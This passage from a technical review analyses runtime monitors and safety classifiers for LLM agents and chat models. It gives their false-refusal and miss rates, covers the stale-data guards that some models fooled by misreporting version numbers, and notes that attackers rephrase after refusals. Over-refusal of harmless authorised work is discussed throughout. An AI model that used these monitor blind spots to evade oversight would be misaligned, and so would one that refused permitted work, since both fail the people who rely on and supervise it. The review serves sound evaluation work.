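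How the monitor explains a block also affects whether the agent retries the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, blocked actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often four small models tried them again. The models retried after 48.2% of blocks when told only that the data had changed and that they had seen a possibly outdated copy. Adding the current data to the notice reduced this to 26.6%, adding that a safety condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%. Compiled rules have an advantage here because the monitor can identify which condition failed.

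### How often monitors refuse harmless actions

τ-bench success rates include the effect of false refusals but do not count them separately. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured them by replaying recorded runs through a temporal-logic monitor. They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the rules fired on 70.1% of successful attacks and on 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%.

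If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, these rules would stop about 41 harmless runs for every attack they caught. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using them to select runs for human review, not to block runs automatically.

The false refusals come mainly from missing information. In AgentDojo the user sends a single message at the start, so they cannot approve anything later. The condition "unless someone approved it" can therefore never hold, and each rule becomes a ban on a type of action. The rules fired on 79.2% of harmless runs in the banking tasks, where sending money is normal work, and on 11.1% in the travel tasks.

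Kekatos and colleagues replaced the ban on unapproved payments with a more specific rule that fires only if the recipient never appeared in the customer's account records. On banking tasks, the share of harmless runs affected fell from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. This model had only 25 harmless banking runs, but the same improvement appeared across 700 harmless runs with many models.

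Approval rules should work better on τ-bench, where the customer can answer questions. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs and found that 88.7% changed the database. In 52.5% of all runs, the customer had explicitly approved the change beforehand. A strict approval rule would therefore have stopped about 36% of the runs. Some of those were presumably real violations, and in others the customer may have agreed in words that the search did not detect.

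Mondl and colleagues tested the Cedar translation on replayed runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical-record tasks that has no safety policy. Other researchers had written an 88-rule policy for it and enforced 23 of the rules by hand. The Cedar rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the non-adversarial runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before writing.

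Mondl and colleagues present the high block rate as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. That may be true, but a monitor that blocks nearly all ordinary write attempts would also stop the agent from doing its job. They measured coverage but not task success, so it is unclear whether an agent could satisfy the rules by asking for confirmation. They do warn that developers tend to switch off overly strict protection.

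VeriGuard made fewer errors of this kind on two tests of access rules. It made no mistakes on the patient-database test. The other test restricted what certain users could do on websites. There, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of violations, and about 9% of its blocks were false refusals. GuardAgent, an earlier system, made no false refusals on the website test but missed 20% of the violations.

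### Stale information

AgentSpec, NOMOS and similar systems check an action when the agent proposes it, as Zheng and colleagues point out, but the data may change before the action takes effect. A common precaution is to give each record a version number and block the action if the number has changed since the agent read the record. This precaution also blocks actions after harmless changes, such as a new entry in an audit log.

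Zheng and colleagues compared three guards on 16 operations in a real database, such as restarting a job or granting a role. They tested each guard on 1,600 harmless changes and a set of harmful ones.

| Guard blocks if | Harmless changes blocked | Actions safely completed, all trials | Median check time |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| the record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
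| a listed safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |

None of the guards permitted an unsafe action in these trials, so the third guard was as safe as the others, and the difference in speed is negligible. The percentages depend on the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose. In a busier test, where 16 programs changed records and 70% of the changes were harmless, the version check blocked 45.5% of all attempts because of harmless changes.

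The third guard detects only the dangers covered by its list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that the list left out, such as an expired approval, and the guard permitted all five. The version check caught three of them because those changes happened to affect the same record, but missed the other two because the change was in a different table. A version check can therefore catch violations of some rules that nobody thought to write, but it produces many more false refusals.

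The guard permitted unsafe actions in 4.9% of decisions when it used the version number that the language model reported, because some models misreported it. It permitted no unsafe actions when the surrounding program kept its own record of the number.

Agent-C's proof assumes that the database does not change between the check and the call. For this to hold in a live system, the database would have to test the rule's conditions in the same operation that makes the call's change, as the third guard does.

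### Errors in translating the rules

All four systems need a person or a model to translate the policy into a formal language. He and colleagues had a language model draft the rules and then went through the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. When they audited their results, they still found wrong or missing rules and corrected them. The perfect conformance they report is therefore to the corrected rules, and in a new deployment, those test results would not be available for correcting the rules.

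Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy text. Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance and 42.1% compliant success with these rules, the same as with the hand-written ones. Claude tended to add unnecessary checks, but they did not lower the score. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one policy, and a mistake in the rules would show up only if one of the 115 tasks depended on it.

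Translation is less reliable elsewhere. A survey from August 2026 reports that only 24.8 to 34.2% of translations into a planning language, a formal notation for actions and goals, were correct on one benchmark. Describing a planning problem is a different task from writing an access rule, so this rate may not apply to the systems above. But if a rule is mistranslated, a proof about it guarantees the wrong property, and if the translated rule is too lenient, the monitor counts some violations as compliant.

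Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. Cedar's tools can detect a contradiction or a rule that never applies, but not a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. Miculicich and colleagues likewise say their guarantee depends on a person confirming that the generated conditions match the user's intent.

Small error rates also compound across formulas. Soteria's airline policy has 24 formulas. If each had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were independent, the chance that all 24 were right would be only 29%. Raising that to 95% would require each formula to have a 99.8% chance of being right.

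## Anthropic's classifiers trained from written rules

Kamath and colleagues could write the retail policy as formulas because a database records who placed each order. No database records whether a conversation breaks a rule against helping people make chemical weapons. A chemistry lesson and a production plan can mention the same compounds, so telling them apart requires understanding the meaning of the whole conversation.

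Anthropic compiles written rules into classifiers, models trained to estimate how likely a text is to break the rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. A trained classifier flags some text that the rules allow and misses some that breaks them, so it is neither a conservative nor a liberal approximation of the rules. No proof limits its error rates, so they have to be measured.

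### From written categories to a classifier

The compilation has five steps.

1. People write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and allowed categories in plain English. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
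3. Further processing multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them in known ways.
4. Two language models learn from these examples and from a pool of ordinary harmless text. The input classifier judges the user's request. The output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, and the system stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.
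5. Developers choose the thresholds that catch the most test attacks within set limits on false refusals. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

The allowed categories matter as much as the forbidden ones. Adding examples of allowed requests to the training data improved detection by more than 40% in one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless requests can use a lower threshold without exceeding its limit on false refusals. The data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier with openly available weights, focus even more on the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests. Of its 1.26 million training and test prompts, 48% are harmless requests close to a forbidden category and 35% are harmful.

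Strict thresholds don't make a classifier sound. An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and testers still extracted some harmful information.

### Refusals, computing cost and detection

The improved 2025 system had a refusal rate 0.38 percentage points higher than the same model without classifiers, measured on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked 95% of attempts to get round the safeguards with methods left out of its training data, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training.

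*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

| | 2025 system | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38% of conversations (added) | 0.05% of queries |
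| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Detection | 95% of test attempts | no comparable percentage |

Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals compares two figures measured on different traffic, under different rules and in different units. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production queries. The successor's refusal rate is about 32% lower than that. The saving in compute is much better supported, since the successor used 3.5% as much compute as their version of the older design.

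For detection, Cunningham and colleagues instead counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the successor, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. This is encouraging, but the successor's rate is based on a single discovery. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and the discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none in the successor.

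### A cheap check before a stronger one

The successor saves computation mostly by dividing the work among successive checks. The first is a linear probe, which uses the language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

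One flag stops the rest of an answer, so a single odd word could cause a false refusal. Cunningham and colleagues therefore smooth the probe's score over neighbouring tokens. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, a stronger, separate classifier reads both sides of the conversation, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. This works well because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers made more similar mistakes, and combining them helped less.

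The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second check. Out of every million queries, that is about 55,000, of which the system refuses about 500 and answers the rest.

This resembles the three-way gate, with the stronger classifier as the slow check, except that the probe never refuses anything on its own. The design in Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is closer to the full gate because it has two thresholds, and the range between them determines how often the system runs a more expensive language model. In both designs, though, the probe's decisions to permit something are estimates, whereas the quick answers from the Horn bounds were provably correct.

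A second check can overturn a wrong suspicion, but it never receives an item that the first check has wrongly cleared. If the first check passes on a share $d_1$ of harmful requests and the second catches a share $d_2$ of those, the system detects

$$d_1 \times d_2$$

of them. With $d_1 = 98\%$ and $d_2 = 95\%$, it detects 93.1%. A perfect second check would raise this only to 98%. The first threshold therefore has to be low enough to send on nearly every harmful request, even if most of what it sends on is harmless.

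The probe keeps scoring while the model writes, so a conversation that looks harmless at first can still reach the stronger classifier. But the system can't take back text that the user has already read. Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifier stopped the response too late in 1.17% of 10,000 test attempts. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, which may expose a missed violation.

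### How many refusals are correct

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means about 500 refusals per million harmless requests, and a rate of 0.38% means 3,800. Whether most refusals are correct depends on what share of all requests is harmful.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the system detects 95% of harmful requests (the 2025 figure, used here for both systems). Of a million requests, 100 are then harmful, and the system refuses 95 of them. The successor also refuses 500 harmless requests, so 95 of its 595 refusals, or 16%, are correct. If only one request in a million is harmful, about one refusal in 527 is correct.

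| Refusal rate on harmless requests | Harmless requests refused per million | Correct refusals if 1 in 10,000 is harmful | Correct refusals if 1 in 1,000,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% | 0.19% |

These figures are based on the assumption that every published refusal is a false one. If the 0.05% also includes refusals of harmful requests, the 16% rises to 19%, and the one-in-a-million case barely changes.

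Better detection would hardly help when harmful requests are this rare. Even if the system caught every one, only 0.2% of its refusals would be correct. For half of its refusals to be correct, it could refuse only about one harmless request per million.

However, a low share of correct refusals doesn't make the system bad. By the cost rule, refusing the flagged requests in the one-in-a-million case is worthwhile if a missed violation is more than about 526 times as harmful as a false refusal. That ratio is easy to accept for detailed help with a chemical weapon, but not for a minor breach of a company's terms of use.

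### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it changed what happens after a classifier flags a request. If the request is about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and Anthropic tells the user. The system works like a shield because it replaces the answer. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards use the same two stages, a probe and then a classifier.

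A weaker answer usually inconveniences a harmless user less than a refusal does. If the inconvenience is a tenth as large, the break-even ratio in the one-in-a-million example falls from 526 to 53, so an operator can justify flagging many more requests. The safety benefit is also smaller, because the weaker model may still answer a harmful request, and then only its own safeguards and lower ability limit the damage.

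Anthropic did flag many more. At launch, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not comparable with the successor's 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and the new rules covered most requests about biology and chemistry, not just those about weapons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it considers probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The cybersecurity classifier added in the redeployment flagged even more harmless coding and debugging requests, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

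In July, Anthropic published the four categories that the cybersecurity classifiers try to tell apart.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | developing ransomware | block |
| High-risk dual use | testing a system by breaking into it | block |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools can already find | allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | debugging | allow, with some blocked by the margin |

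Anthropic defines a "false positive" as blocking a use the classifier is not meant to block. Companies routinely hire people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. When the classifier blocks these people, it does what Anthropic intended, so the block doesn't count as a false positive, even though it is a false refusal for someone doing authorised work. Published improvements in false positives therefore leave out some of the refusals users complain about.

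Complaints about the safeguards began at once. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) shows Claude switching to the weaker model after basic questions about cancer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, calls the safeguards overeager and imprecise. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says several independent organisations reported that they couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity.

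The biology classifier has improved most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, so it doesn't show what share of the remaining ones are mistakes. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but gave no rate for missed violations before or after the change.

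Later models use the same approach with different settings. Fable 5.1's classifiers had fewer false positives than Fable 5's at launch but still triggered more readily than Opus 5's. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may switch to Opus 4.8 for riskier cybersecurity requests, while Opus 5 has no fallback for biology because it is less capable in that field than Fable 5. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, retains strong safeguards in both cybersecurity and biology.

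Anthropic also restricts some users less. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a programme that gives verified security professionals classifiers that block less. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos, which is the same model as Fable without the same restrictions. Verification supplies information that the text of a request lacks. If harmful requests are rarer among verified users, a larger share of the refusals they receive would be mistakes, which is a good reason for a higher blocking threshold for them.

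### What a statistical bound can promise

Measured error rates can support a weaker kind of guarantee. The 2025 figure of 0.38% corresponds to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. If those conversations were a random sample, the true rate was between about 0.2% and 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If a classifier misses none of $n$ randomly chosen harmful requests, its true miss rate is probably below $3/n$. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 harmful requests with no misses.

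Such a bound limits the average error over requests like those in the sample. It guarantees nothing about any particular request, and it no longer applies when the mix of requests changes. Sharma and colleagues' tests show how much this matters.

| Harmless requests | Refused because of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.5% |
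| Users' chemistry questions from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | 26% |

The last rate is more than 40 times the upper limit calculated from ordinary traffic, so a university chemistry department could find the system unusable even though the published figure was accurate. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same detection rate, which suggests that the small ones hadn't learned the chemistry well enough. The refusal rate can also fall when the traffic changes. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and on production traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

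A bound on missed violations is harder to rely on because people who want forbidden help choose their requests deliberately. They can change their wording after a refusal, so their next requests are not a random sample from an earlier test set. The 95% detection rate also comes from attempts aimed at only ten questions, so the thousands of attempts are less informative than they appear. A proof that $L \subseteq S$ would cover every input the model allows, however someone chose it.

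*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, so any measured rate describes the classifier only at the time of the test.

An operator can update the estimate of false refusals by counting refusals on new traffic, because nearly all requests are harmless. The same method doesn't work for missed violations. If one request in a million is harmful and the classifier catches 95% of them, reviewers would have to read about 20 million permitted requests to find one it missed.
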